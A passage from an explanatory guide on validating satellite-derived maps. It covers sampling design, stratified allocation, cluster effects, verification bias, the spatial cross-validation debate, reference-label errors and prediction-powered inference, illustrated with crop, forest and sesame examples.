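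The ministry can reuse the 400 points to test another vendor's map, as long as it keeps the original weights. Suppose the second map correctly labels 130 of the 200 points on the land the first map flagged, and 196 of the 200 points elsewhere. Its accuracy is 130 × 0.05% + 196 × 0.45%, or 94.7%, which is higher than the first map's 92.5%. Raw counts would wrongly rank the first map higher, since it is right at 330 points and the second at 326.

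### How many points, and where to put them

For a simple random sample, the usual formula for the number of points is

n = z²p(1 − p) / d².

Here p is the accuracy the buyer expects, d is the margin it will accept, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Tyukavina and colleagues give the example of a map that should be about 90% accurate, with a margin of 2 percentage points. The formula gives 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02², or 864 sample points. Doubling the margin to 4 percentage points cuts the sample to 216. A buyer with no idea of the accuracy can set p to 0.5, the value that requires the largest sample, which gives 384 for a margin of 5 percentage points. The formula also works within one stratum. To estimate a precision of around 70% to within 5 percentage points, the ministry would need about 323 flagged sample points.

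The formula does not include the size of the region, so a sample of 864 points is as informative about a continent as about a district, unless the sample covers a large part of the population. But a ministry that wants the same margin in each of ten districts needs 864 points in each. *Accuracy Assessment of the Global Forest Cover Map for the Year 2020* (Colditz, Verhegghen and colleagues, 2025) used 21,752 sample units. That is far more than a global average requires, but it was enough to show that errors were concentrated in open dry forests, for example in eastern Brazil and central Australia.

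How to divide the points between strata depends on which figure matters most. If the error rates in the worked example stayed the same, 400 points would give these margins:

| Flagged points / unflagged points | Precision | Recall | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 200 (equal) | ±6.4 | ±14.6 | ±2.8 |
| 100 / 300 | ±9.0 | ±12.2 | ±2.4 |
| 40 / 360 (in proportion to area) | ±14.4 | ±11.8 | ±2.5 |

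Neyman allocation minimises the margin for overall accuracy by giving each stratum a share of the points in proportion to W_h √(a_h(1 − a_h)). It would put 76 points on flagged land and 324 elsewhere. A buyer who cares about several figures has to compromise. Olofsson and colleagues suggest giving each rare class 50 to 100 points and dividing the rest in proportion to area. In their example, a hypothetical forest map, deforestation and new forest together covered 3.5% of the land. With 75 of about 640 points in each of those two classes, the precision for deforestation was 88% plus or minus 7 points. A proportional split would have made the standard error of that precision estimate two to four times larger. Recall for deforestation was less certain, at 75% plus or minus 21 points.

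A poor allocation widens the intervals but does not bias the estimates, so a buyer who guesses the error rates badly can still trust the result. Surveyors can also start with about 50 points in each stratum, estimate the error rates from them, and then decide where to add more.

### Rare classes

Recall is hardest to estimate when the class is rare. Of the 1,000 plots in the earlier sesame example, the model flagged 30 and missed 8 of the 20 that were truly sesame, so its true recall is 60%. Suppose inspectors visit all 30 flagged plots, confirm 12 as sesame, and then visit a random tenth of the other 970. Those 97 visits have about a 43% chance of finding none of the missed plots, in which case the ministry would estimate recall at 100%. If the inspectors find one, it represents ten plots, and the estimate drops to 12/22, or 55%. If they find two, it drops to 38%. Over many such surveys,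 the estimated number of missed plots would average the correct eight, but the recall estimates would not average 60%.

A third stratum can help if the buyer has some idea where the misses are. Suppose 6 of the 8 missed plots are among the 100 unflagged plots where the model was least confident. Visiting 50 of those 100 would find about three of the six misses, each representing only two plots. The inspectors must still visit some of the other 870, because an unvisited stratum could contain any number of misses. On land-cover maps, omissions often lie along the edges of the mapped class, so Tyukavina and colleagues suggest making a narrow buffer around it a separate stratum.

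Their worked example of forest loss in Nepal shows how much a few points can matter even with this precaution. A pilot sample placed 100 points in each of six strata. On land mapped as forest loss, 85 of the 100 points were truly loss. On land mapped as stable non-forest, only one was, but that stratum covers 46% of the country, so that point accounted for about a sixth of the estimated loss. From the pilot data, the map's estimated precision is 85% and its estimated recall is about 48%. To halve the standard error of the total, they planned to sample 571 points in the stable non-forest stratum, more than in any other.

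When a sample contains no errors, the usual formulas also give a standard error of zero, as though the map were certain to be perfect. Under a better method, finding no mistakes in 50 randomly drawn flagged points is still compatible with a commission error of up to 4.5%. For 20 points, the limit is 10.9%. *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues, 2023) tested eleven maps against reference data for Mali in which only about 2% of points were cropland. For seven of the maps, the standard error of recall was 15 or 16 percentage points, a margin of about 30 percentage points either way. One map labelled none of the reference points as cropland, and its recall is reported as 0 with a standard error of 0.

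### Points that come in clusters

Travel is often the largest cost of a field survey, so teams tend to visit several points near each village. Neighbouring points resemble each other. If a map mistakes one terraced field for pasture, it will probably mistake the next one too, so the second visit adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

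Here m is the number of points in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between errors within a cluster. With 20 points per village and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. Four hundred points in 20 villages are then equivalent to 400/2.9, or about 138 independent points, and the margin of error is 1.7 times as wide as the simple formula gives. By the same arithmetic, a panel of nine language-model judges had only about two effective votes.

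Extra points in the same villages add little information. At this correlation, 20 villages can never provide more information than 200 independent points, however many fields the teams visit in each. Ten points in each of 40 villages would provide about as much as 211 independent points. Olofsson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for measuring land cover in Europe, a 10 km by 10 km square carried no more information than 25 scattered points. They advise using clusters only when the savings are substantial. The correlation is rarely known in advance, but a pilot in a few villages can give a rough value.

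Cluster sampling does not bias the results if the surveyors choose the villages at random and record the chances of selection. The common mistake is to analyze the 400 points as if they were independent, which makes the reported interval much too narrow.

### Places nobody can reach

Some sampled points will be in a conflict zone, across a flooded river or on land whose owner refuses entry. A probability sample requires every place to have some chance of selection, and a place that surveyors can never visit has none. Olofsson and colleagues accept that this happens in practice and ask surveyors to document how much of the region they could not assess. They are stricter about the second condition, that the chances of selection be known, and find it hard to imagine rigorous work without it.

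If a survey team cannot reach a sampled point, it is better to record the point as missing than to replace it with the nearest accessible one, because replacement gives accessible places an extra chance of selection that nobody can calculate. The ministry can then work out how much the missing points could change the accuracy estimate. Suppose the teams could not enter 15% of the region and found 92.5% accuracy in the rest. If the map were wrong everywhere in the missing area, overall accuracy would be 0.85 × 92.5%, or 79%. If it were right everywhere there, overall accuracy would be 94%. The gap between these limits always equals the missing share, so losing 5% of the region would leave only a 5-point range, before allowing for sampling error. The ministry can also define its population as the accessible land, but it must then say that the result does not apply elsewhere.

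If remote places are expensive but possible to visit, the surveyors can treat them as a separate stratum, visit fewer points there, and give each of those points a larger weight. This widens the interval a little, but every place can still be selected.

Data cleaning can also remove points after the visit. When the FAO project in Senegal prepared the 2018 farm survey for mapping, its cleaning rules cut 16,861 recorded points to 12,056 by dropping those that seemed to mix several land covers. The rules would also have removed most rice points, which were at the edges of fields, probably because it is hard to walk to the middle of a rice field. The team kept these points by moving each one to the middle of its field by hand. In a validation survey, a rule like this could remove most of one crop's points and leave an accuracy figure that describes mainly the other crops.

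### Checking only the flagged cases

Checking only the cases a model flags costs little and often happens unplanned, because inspectors follow up on flagged cases. As the sesame table showed, these checks measure precision but not recall. In the worked example, recall would be 100% if none of the unflagged land were crop, 61% if 5% of it were, and 28% if 20% were.

The result is more misleading if inspectors also check a few unflagged cases and someone pools all the records. Suppose an agriculture office has inspected 1,000 flagged points and 100 unflagged ones, with the same error rates as before, and found 700 crop points on flagged land and 5 elsewhere. The map then appears to have flagged 700 of 705 crop points, a recall of 99%, when the true figure is still 61%. The more flagged points the office inspects, the closer the apparent recall gets to 100%, although the map has not changed.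 Medical statisticians call this verification bias. Doctors tend to order the definitive test mainly for patients whose first test was positive, which makes the first test seem to miss fewer cases than it does.

Weighting corrects the bias if the office chose the unflagged points at random, but increases it if the inspectors went where they suspected a mistake. For example, inspectors following tip-offs might find crops at 15 of 20 unflagged points, and weighting those points as a random sample would imply that 75% of all unflagged land is cropland.

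A random sample also distinguishes the two models from the previous section, which had wrong-refusal rates of 25% and 50% but produced the same appeal record. Interviews with 100 randomly chosen refused households, whether or not they had appealed, would give an interval of about 17% to 33% for the first model and 40% to 60% for the second. To learn how many ineligible households it accepted, the office also has to interview a sample of accepted applicants.

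### When only convenience data exist

Many buyers and vendors already have reference labels that were not randomly sampled, such as points along roads, old research plots or farms that a partner organisation works with. These are convenience data, and collecting more of them does not correct the selection bias. Suppose a map is right on 95% of land near roads and 80% elsewhere, and 30% of the region is near a road. Its true accuracy is then 84.5%. Five thousand roadside points would give 95% plus or minus 0.6 points, a narrow interval around the wrong figure. Two hundred random points from the whole region would give about 84.5% plus or minus 5 points.

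*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* reports that probability samples are rarely available in ecology, and researchers have argued about what to do without one. The usual substitute is cross-validation. Random cross-validation splits the data into folds at random. Spatial cross-validation holds out whole areas, or removes the training points around each test point, so that the model cannot rely on near neighbours.

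*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier et al., 2020) makes the best-known case for the spatial version. Its model predicts forest biomass from satellite and environmental data and was trained on inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries. With random cross-validation, the model explained 53% of the variation in biomass (R² = 0.53), with a typical error of 19%. When the data were grouped into 44 areas and the model was tested on areas it had not seen, it explained only 14% of the variation. Its error rose to 26%, barely better than the 27.7% from predicting the average everywhere. The model explained almost none of the variation when the nearest training data were more than 100 km away.

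The team also trained a model on geographic coordinates alone, and it did about as well as the full one. This is strong evidence that the full model mainly used the satellite and climate variables to identify a pixel's location and then predicted the biomass of nearby plots. Random cross-validation could not expose this, because almost every test pixel had training pixels close by.

Wadoux and colleagues replied in 2021 with *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. Linnenbrink and colleagues, who repeated and extended its Amazon simulation, summarise its argument that holding out whole areas forces the model to predict far from its data, even if the finished map will seldom have to do so. In the simulation, spatial cross-validation greatly overstated the errors when the training points were scattered more or less at random. Wadoux and colleagues advised probability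 sampling, with random cross-validation as a possible fallback, and rejected spatial cross-validation altogether. But they also found, in agreement with Ploton's team, that random cross-validation made maps look considerably too accurate when the training points were clustered.

Much of the disagreement concerns which quantity the test should estimate. Suppose a map is right on 95% of land near its training points and 70% of land far from them, and the points lie in a few tight clusters. Random cross-validation tests the model only near other points and gives about 95%, while spatial cross-validation tests it only far from them and gives about 70%. The map's true accuracy is 90% if 80% of the region is near a cluster, but 75% if only 20% is. Neither method accounts for that share. Ploton's team had data in dense clusters with large gaps between them, so the random figure was almost certainly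 too high for their map as a whole, but their figure for distances beyond 100 km describes only the parts farthest from the data.

Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, asked whether anyone can assess the quality of such maps, either as a whole or in particular places. Their area of applicability, described earlier, limits where the cross-validation figure applies. Nearest neighbour distance matching instead changes the test, choosing the folds so that the distances between test and training points resemble those between the map's locations and the training points. In the example above, a region that was mostly near the clusters would be tested mostly at short distances from the training points.

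Linnenbrink and colleagues compared the approaches in their simulated Amazon, repeating the test 100 times for each of four layouts of training points, from randomly scattered to entirely outside the mapped area. Distance matching estimated the error accurately in the first three layouts. When the points were entirely outside the mapped area, it was too optimistic, as were the other approaches. They therefore recommend methods that adapt to the region being mapped, but their evidence comes from simulations of one variable in one place, and two of the three researchers also helped develop distance matching.

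As of 2026, both camps prefer a probability sample but still disagree about the best substitute. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) calls spatial cross-validation essential where a probability sample is impractical, while Linnenbrink and colleagues note that several recent studies cite Wadoux's paper to justify random cross-validation. The 2025 protocol from Tyukavina and colleagues treats cross-validation only as a test of the model behind a map, not as an assessment of the map's accuracy. It also rejects the idea that surveyors must keep their points away from training locations, because those locations are part of the map and the result would describe only the rest of it if they were left out.

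The dispute matters most to a buyer whose own region already contains clusters of labelled points, and who can reasonably use distance matching for a provisional figure. A vendor that trained its crop model in Iowa and sells it in Malawi is in the fourth layout, where no way of splitting the American data gave a reliable answer, so the ministry needs local visits. When planning them, the ministry can still use its roadside points to get rough error rates for the sample-size formula. The points can also supplement a random sample, although Tyukavina and colleagues report that the gain in precision is generally small.

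## Making reference labels in the field and from images

Someone has to find the right answer for each case randomly selected for checking, and may get it wrong. A wrong reference label can make a correct model output look like an error, or hide a real error if the model made the same mistake.

In *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues, 2026), two people separately labelled 385 random points in an 11 by 9 km block of Maine. At each point they looked at a three-by-three grid of spots on aerial and satellite images, chose the dominant land cover, and recorded how confident they were. Neither could see the official US crop map, which had supplied the model's training labels. They agreed on 351 points. For 28 of the other 34 they used the more confident label, and they settled the last six together using images from several years.

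### Visits, interviews, crop cuts and images

| Method | What it needs | What it can establish | What it often misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field visit | Travel and permission to enter, in the right season | Which crops are growing, including mixtures | Past seasons, and crops too young to recognise |
| Household interview | A willing respondent | Income, spending, past planting | Whatever people misremember or don't know |
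| Crop cut (harvesting and weighing part of a plot) | A visit at harvest time | Yield | Variation across the rest of the plot |
| Expert reading of images | Clear, sharp images from the right dates | Land cover in places no team can reach, and in past years | Small fields, many crop types, anything indoors |

Field visits are slow and don't guarantee correct labels. For a pilot survey in Uganda, FAO planned about 30 days for two teams of five enumerators and a driver, with half a day for each area of 81 points. Enumerators misidentified some crops at an early stage of growth, and some struggled with fields that held more than one crop.

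Interviews can cover things that no image shows, but a nationally representative household survey typically costs $1.5 to 2 million, according to a review by Burke, Driscoll and colleagues (2020), *Using satellite imagery to understand and promote sustainable development*. Changing a questionnaire's recall period or list of items can produce spending estimates more than 25% below those from household diaries. A welfare office that checks predicted incomes against interviews may therefore blame the model for errors caused by the questionnaire.

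Respondents sometimes don't know the facts they are asked to report. *How much can we trust farmer self-reported data on crop varieties?*, by Ilukor, Kilic and colleagues, compared what cassava farmers in Malawi said they grew with DNA tests of the plants. The farmers' reports overstated the use of improved varieties by a factor of 19. DNA testing added about $25 per household to the cost. *Estimating the direct and indirect effects of improved seed adoption on yields* (2025) reports the opposite error in Ethiopia, where some maize farmers were growing improved varieties without knowing it.

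*How accurate are yield estimates from crop cuts?* (Kosmowski, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2021) compares quick ways of estimating yield with complete harvests of 237 Ethiopian maize plots, which took an average of 218 minutes per plot and 12 to 20 labourers. Farmers' predictions took one minute to collect and were wrong by an average of 2.3 tonnes per hectare, on plots that yielded about 6. Harvesting a randomly chosen eighth of the plot took 27 minutes of the enumerator's time, plus hired labour, and cut the error to 1.1 tonnes per hectare. Squares of 16 square metres gave almost exactly the right average across all plots when placed at random, but overestimated it by about 15% when placed in the middle of the plot. Even the random squares were often wrong about individual plots, so they suit a buyer who wants a regional average better than one who must settle a single farmer's insurance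 claim.

Image reading is the quickest way to cover a large area. Estes, Wussah and colleagues (2024), in *A region-wide, multi-year set of crop field boundary labels for Africa*, collected 42,403 sets of hand-drawn field boundaries, most of them in under five months. Their software mixed expert-labelled images into each person's work, one in ten at first, and scored the match from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.75 for the area under crops, 0.33 for the number of fields and 0.05 for the position of field edges. The images had a resolution of 4.8 metres, too coarse to separate the smallest fields. These labels could reasonably test a map of where cropland is, but not a map of individual fields. The experts also worked from images, so the scores measure agreement between image readers rather than accuracy on the ground.

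### Definitions, dates and locations

Two labellers can look at the same field and label it differently because they use different definitions. The US Department of Agriculture publishes a map layer that counts land as cultivated if farmers cropped it in at least two of the previous five years. Mughees and colleagues built their labels from a single year's crop map and put fallow land in the non-cultivated class. A field that grew potatoes from 2019 to 2022 and lay fallow in 2023 is cultivated under the first definition but not the second. If such fields cover 8% of a region, a map that is perfect under one definition will be 92% accurate under the other, and a larger sample will not remove the difference.

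Intercropping causes a similar problem. If the reference label records only the main crop, correctly detecting beans between the maize counts as a false alarm. Enumerators can avoid this by recording every crop in the field. Definitions can also differ. "Forest" can mean land that currently has trees or land managed for timber, including felled areas, and "poor" can describe what a household owns or what it consumes. Later sections cover how these two mismatches affected forest maps and welfare programmes.

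Labels also have to describe the right season. The land-cover dataset *FLAIR-HUB* (2025) uses, among other sources, France's register of farm parcels, which relies on farmers' declarations. The register's quality standard allows about 2% of declared crop types to be wrong, and never more than 5%. But parcels are digitised before sowing, on images from earlier years, so boundaries between neighbouring parcels can be off by up to 5 metres.

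The location error a buyer can tolerate depends on the use, and *Treatment Geometry and Causal Identification with Earth Observation Data* (2026) states that no universal threshold exists. In Senegal, FAO found that a tablet could place an enumerator up to 30 metres from the true position if the enumerator did not wait for the signal to settle. A square plot of a tenth of a hectare is about 32 metres wide, so a reading taken in the middle could land on a neighbour's crop. Locations in public household surveys are much less precise. Burke and colleagues note that publishers commonly move village coordinates by up to 2 km in towns and 5 km in the countryside to protect privacy, which makes the surveys a poor check on a detailed poverty map.

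Small location errors can have large effects on totals. Azzari, Jain and colleagues, in *Understanding the Requirements for Surveys to Support Satellite-Based Crop Type Mapping* (2021), trained maize maps on survey plots whose locations were recorded in different ways. Cruder methods made the maps only slightly less accurate but led them to overstate Malawi's maize area by 8% to 24%. Recording the full plot boundary, or every corner, worked best.

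FAO published criteria in 2025 for farm surveys that must also serve satellite work:

- Enumerators visit when the crop is visible enough to identify.
- They record the position of the field or point itself, because the position of the household is not enough.
- Each sampled unit is at least as large as the area the satellite measures, and uniform inside.
- The survey includes a minimum number of samples of minor crops and intercrops.
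- Enumerators note conditions such as weeds, sparse cover, waterlogging and trees.

Analysts then use satellite images to check each sample's position and uniformity, and whether its greenness over the season resembles that of other samples with the same label.

FAO credits the approach with raising the accuracy of crop maps in Senegal from 78% to over 85%. However, the 78% is for a national map of seven crops, while the higher figure comes from a pilot in one department with three main crops, so the new protocol may explain only part of the gain. FAO wants the result confirmed at a larger scale.

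The satellite checks suit training data better than validation data. Deleting suspicious points can thin out particular crops, as the cleaning rules in Senegal nearly did with rice. It also removes many of the cases that a satellite model is most likely to get wrong, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Surveyors collecting validation data should revisit suspicious points instead of deleting them.

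### Agreement between labellers

The usual way to check label quality is to have two people label the same cases separately. Agreement varies widely with the task. In *BD Open LULC Map* (2025), a land-cover dataset for Dhaka, two groups of annotators agreed on 95% of forest pixels and 88% of road pixels. In the African field-boundary project, two supervisors judged simply whether each of 190 pieces of work was good enough, and they agreed on only 74%. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* reports an older study of the Amazon in which experts agreed on 92% of primary forest but 49% of regrowing forest.

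Raw agreement looks flattering when one class is rare. Suppose two people label 1,000 plots and each marks 20 as sesame, but only 10 of those are the same plots. They agree on 980 plots, or 98%, although they disagree on 20 of the 30 plots that either of them called sesame. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

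Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each labeller assigned the same number of each label at random. In the example, p_e is 0.02² + 0.98², or 96.1%, and kappa is 0.49. The two labellers in Maine agreed on 91.2% of points, with a kappa of 0.63.

*Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026), a benchmark of plant images, describes a "kappa paradox" in which labellers who agree on almost every case can still get a low kappa score when more than 90% of cases fall in one category. Foody, in *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient*, argues that chance agreement is irrelevant to accuracy and that kappa values are hard to interpret. A buyer can avoid the dispute over kappa by asking for the full table of who labelled what, which shows how often the labellers agreed on the rare class.

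As with models, agreement does not prove accuracy. If the two labellers in Maine were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, 91.2% agreement would imply that each was right about 95% of the time, but both may have misread the same ambiguous pastures. So someone else has to check cases on which the labellers agreed. The Dhaka team gave experts 10% of the agreed pixels in each class, and the experts confirmed at least 98.5% of them. The plant-image team had an expert recheck 500 images that nobody had flagged as doubtful, and 96.2% were labelled correctly. But experts who look at the same images can repeat the same mistakes, so field visits to a few of the agreed cases would be a stronger test.

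### What wrong labels do to the verdict

Suppose a task has two possible answers, and a model and a set of reference labels are each right on 90% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of cases and both are wrong on 1%. They therefore agree on 82%, so a buyer who treats the labels as ground truth will conclude that the model is 82% accurate. If they are wrong on the same cases, they agree on every case and the model appears to be 100% accurate.

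Burke and colleagues consider the first situation common, and argue that published scores often understate how good satellite models are. In one example, a model of maize yields in Uganda performed twice as well against high-quality measurements as against noisy ones. Three members of the team founded a company that sells such estimates. The argument holds only if label errors are mostly random, but there is other evidence for it. Mughees and colleagues trained a model on the official crop map, and it matched the human labels at 95.3% of the points in Maine, compared with 91.7% for the map itself. A model can average out scattered mistakes in its training labels, but this one would have learned any mistake that the official map made consistently.

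Label errors distort results more when a class is rare. Foody simulated this in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (2023) and *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*. With labels that were 86% accurate, a class covering 1% of the land appeared to cover 14.7%, because the labels wrongly put 14% of everything else into it. By the same arithmetic, a model that truly found 85% of that class would appear to find only 19%.

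When the labels and the model are wrong on the same cases, the model looks more accurate than it is. Foody simulated a model with no more skill than a coin toss and tested it on labels that were wrong for 30% of cases, all of which the model also got wrong. The model would agree with the labels on 80% of cases, the 50% it got right and the 30% both got wrong. Such overlap is likely when labels and predictions come from the same evidence. *A Dual-Track Curation-and-Classification Framework for Resolving Ground-Truth Label Noise* (2026) describes a "gold-standard" set of 100 points for mapping wheat in Punjab, India. The team made it by inspecting satellite images and each point's greenness curve from Sentinel-2, the satellite that also supplied the map's data. If another crop greens up at the same time as wheat, both the labels and the map may show it as wheat.

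This is why Foody calls ground truth mythical and concludes that most accuracy assessments, perhaps virtually all, are biased. Guidelines for map makers advise using reference data more accurate than the map, but he points out that this does not remove the bias. His simulations, which use invented models and assumed patterns of error, support this. They show that small label errors can matter a great deal, especially for rare classes, but they do not measure how wrong any particular published figure is.

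### Correcting for known label errors

If the buyer knows how often the labels are wrong, and the errors are independent of the model's, it can correct the result. When the labels are equally accurate for both classes,

model's accuracy = (agreement + label accuracy − 1) / (2 × label accuracy − 1).

With 82% agreement and 90% accurate labels, this is 0.72/0.8, or 90%.

Precision and recall need separate error rates for each class. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the formulas for medical tests. Let r be the share of true positives that the labels call positive, and s the share of true negatives that they call negative. Of n cases, the model flags F, the labels call L positive, and B are both flagged and labelled positive. Then

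true positives in the sample: P = (L − (1 − s)n) / (r + s − 1)

true positives among the flagged cases: T = (B − (1 − s)F) / (r + s − 1).

Recall is T/P and precision is T/F, where P is the number of patients who have the condition, F is the number the test flags, and T is the number it flags correctly. In Sherwin's example, the reference standard calls 50 of 110 patients positive, and the test flags 50 patients, 38 of whom the reference standard also calls positive. Measured against the reference standard, recall and precision are both 76%. If the reference standard's sensitivity (r) is 90% and its specificity (s) is 85%, then P is 44.7 and T is 40.7, so recall is 91% and precision is 81%.

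The correction is sensitive to the error rates. If s were 80% instead of 85%, the corrected recall would be 100%. A vendor could therefore raise its score considerably by assuming slightly worse labels, so the buyer needs measured error rates.

It can get them by checking a random subset of the labels against a better source, such as DNA tests, complete harvests or a second visit by an agronomist. Burke and colleagues recommend reserving a small set of such high-quality data for testing. The subset also shows whether the labels and the model are wrong on the same cases, in which case Sherwin's formulas do not apply. But it has to be fairly large. If an agronomist finds that 100 of the checked plots are truly not crop, and the labels were right about 85 of them, the margin of error on s is about 7 points either way, so the corrected recall in the example could be anywhere from about 83% to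 100%.

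## Combining a small labelled sample with the model's predictions

A labelled random sample of a few hundred cases gives an unbiased estimate with a wide margin of error. The model's predictions for every case give an estimate with almost no sampling error, but it may be biased. Prediction-powered inference combines the two: the buyer averages the predictions over all cases, measures their average error on the labelled sample, and subtracts that error from the average. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows that the resulting confidence intervals are valid however good or bad the model is.

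### The estimator and its variance

Suppose the buyer has a prediction f for each of N cases and a reference label Y for a random sample of n cases. To estimate the average of Y, such as the share of land under crops, the buyer calculates

estimate = (average of f over all N cases) + (average of Y − f over the n labelled cases)

variance = Var(Y − f) / n + Var(f) / N.

N is usually so large that the last term hardly matters, and it disappears if the N cases are the whole population. The survey alone would have a variance of Var(Y) / n, so the predictions reduce the variance if the errors, Y − f, vary less than the answers, Y.

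The crop map from the survey example flags 10% of the region, misses crops on 4.5% of it and wrongly flags 3%, so the true share is 11.5%. If the ministry labels 400 simple random points, those labels alone give a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points. At each point, the label minus the map's prediction, Y − f, is 1 for a missed crop, −1 for a false flag and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 0.075, compared with 0.102 for Y, so combining the labels with the map's predictions reduces the margin to 2.7 points. Without the map, the ministry would need 544 labels to get the same margin, and this number is called the effective sample size.

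Combining the survey with the map improves the estimate by correcting for an unlucky draw. Suppose 48 of the 400 survey points are flagged, instead of the expected 40. Teams find crops on 34 of these and on 18 of the other points, so the survey alone gives 52/400, or 13%. But the ministry knows that the map flags only 10% of the region. It corrects that figure by adding the 18 points the map missed and subtracting the 14 it wrongly flagged. The result is 10% + (18 − 14)/400, or 11%, which is closer to the truth.

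Survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1970s under the name "difference estimator", as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the two methods are algebraically identical and argues that PPI users should borrow the survey field's diagnostics and its rules for allocating labels. PPI adds methods for medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and treats the model as a black box.

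The formula can also estimate a model's accuracy. Y is then 1 if the model is right about a case and 0 if it is wrong, and f is its confidence. In the earlier example with four levels of confidence, the model's average confidence on the buyer's plots was 84%. If its true accuracy there is 73%, a random labelled sample will reveal the gap of about 11 points. The predictions add little precision in this case, because confidence only weakly predicts which answers are wrong. With 400 labels from a large region with the same mix of plots, the margin is 4.1 points, compared with 4.4 from the labels alone.

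Recall was the most uncertain figure in the stratified survey of 200 flagged and 200 unflagged points, with a margin of 14.6 percentage points. The model's scores can narrow this margin, although the map's labels cannot, because the strata are already based on them. Suppose the model gives a crop probability of 30% to a tenth of the unflagged land and 0% to the rest, and crops actually cover 32% and 2% of these areas. Using the scores would cut the margin to 13.3 percentage points.

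### When the predictions make the estimate worse

The sesame model had a precision of 40% and a recall of 60% on a crop that covers 2% of plots. In a large region with the same error rates, 400 random labels alone would estimate sesame's share with a margin of 1.4 points. Adding the predictions would widen the margin to 1.6 points, which is equivalent to losing almost 100 labels. For a rare class, the basic method helps only if precision is above roughly 50%, because below that the model flags more false cases than true ones.

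Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the predictions a weight, λ:

estimate = (average of Y over the labelled cases) + λ × (average of f over all cases − average of f over the labelled cases).

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the model. The variance is smallest when

λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f)),

which the buyer can estimate from the same data. For the sesame model, λ is 0.39 and the margin falls to 1.2 points, equivalent to about 520 labels. For the crop map, λ is 0.65, the difference between the 70% chance that a flagged point has crops and the 5% chance that an unflagged one does. Its margin falls to 2.5 points, the same as for a stratified sample with points in proportion to area.

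In simulations with 10,000 unlabelled cases and three levels of noise in the predictions, the weighted version was essentially never worse than the labels alone or the original method, and with moderate noise it was clearly better than both. The theory behind this is for large samples, because estimates of λ from small ones are imprecise. Small samples can also make the interval too narrow. For example, if none of the labelled cases contains an error, the original method's formula gives a margin close to zero, as the usual survey formulas do.

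### Two tests on Amazon deforestation

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the original method on 1,596 parcels of Amazon land with reference labels for forest loss between 2000 and 2015. In each of 100 trials, they kept the labels for a random subset and used predictions from satellite images for the rest. The interval from the predictions alone was narrow and missed the true deforestation rate. The combined method needed 21 labels to show that there had been any deforestation, while the classical survey estimate needed 35.

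That comparison does not count the labels used in making the model. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) notes that the earlier team had used some of its labelled data to adjust a general forest-cover model to the task. A buyer with few labels would have to use some of them for this adjustment, and could not then use the same ones to measure the model's errors.

Their alternative, cross-prediction, uses every label for both purposes:

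1. Split the labelled cases into ten folds.
2. Train ten models, each on nine of the folds.
3. Measure each model's errors on the fold it did not see.
4. Average the ten models' predictions over the unlabelled cases, and correct the result by the average error from step 3.

Zrnic and Candès tested cross-prediction on 3,192 labelled Amazon parcels, using 319, 638 or 957 of the labels at a time. It gave narrower intervals than either the labels alone or the original method with a tenth of the labels set aside for training. Its results also depended less on which parcels had labels. With 319 labels, the ends of its intervals had a standard deviation across trials of 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points, against 2.0 to 2.4 for the other two methods.

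Two shortcuts made the intervals less reliable. Leaving out the correction made them miss the true rate far more often than the intended 10% of the time. Training one model on all the labels and then measuring its errors on those same labels also made the intervals too narrow, because a model makes smaller errors on cases it has trained on and the correction therefore comes out too small. This second problem faded as the number of labels grew.

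### Relationships estimated from maps

Governments and researchers also use maps to study how variables are related, for example whether forest disappears faster near roads. They usually fit a regression, whose coefficients measure how much one variable changes with another when the others stay the same. Errors in a map can distort these coefficients even if the map is accurate overall.

Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024), in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, correct for this in a similar way. They fit the regression to the whole map, then fit it twice more on the labelled points, once with the map's values and once with the reference labels. The difference between the last two shows how far the map distorts each coefficient, and they add it to the result for the whole map. They tried the method on four problems:

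| Outcome studied | Map points | Labelled points | Variables taken from maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation, Brazilian Amazon | 963,548 | 1,386 | Outcome |
| Tree cover, United States | 983,238 | 983 | Outcome |
| Housing prices, United States | 46,418 | 500 | Night-time lights, road length |
| Forest cover, United States | 67,968 | 500 | Outcome, population |

For housing prices and forest cover, the team had reference values at every point, so it knew the true coefficients. The maps alone gave coefficients with errors from −18.9% to +64.3%, and only one of their confidence intervals contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained all the true values. Across the four problems, a survey would have needed 1.2 to 16.7 times as many labels to produce intervals as narrow as the corrected ones. The largest gain was for household income in the housing regression, where the map-based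 coefficient was almost unbiased.

In the Amazon, the map alone showed a clear link between deforestation and distance from the nearest river, but the corrected interval was compatible with no link. A high accuracy score does not rule out this kind of problem. In one simulation, a population map explained 92% of the variation in true population, yet using it nearly doubled the estimated link between population and forest cover because the map compressed high values.

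The method corrects estimates towards the labels, which may themselves be wrong. Zrnic and Candès describe the labels in the Amazon problem as the product of field visits, but Lu and colleagues, citing the same source, say the labellers worked from satellite image series and Google Earth. If Lu and colleagues are right, the corrected estimates are unbiased relative to the image readers' labels, and any consistent mistake in those labels remains.

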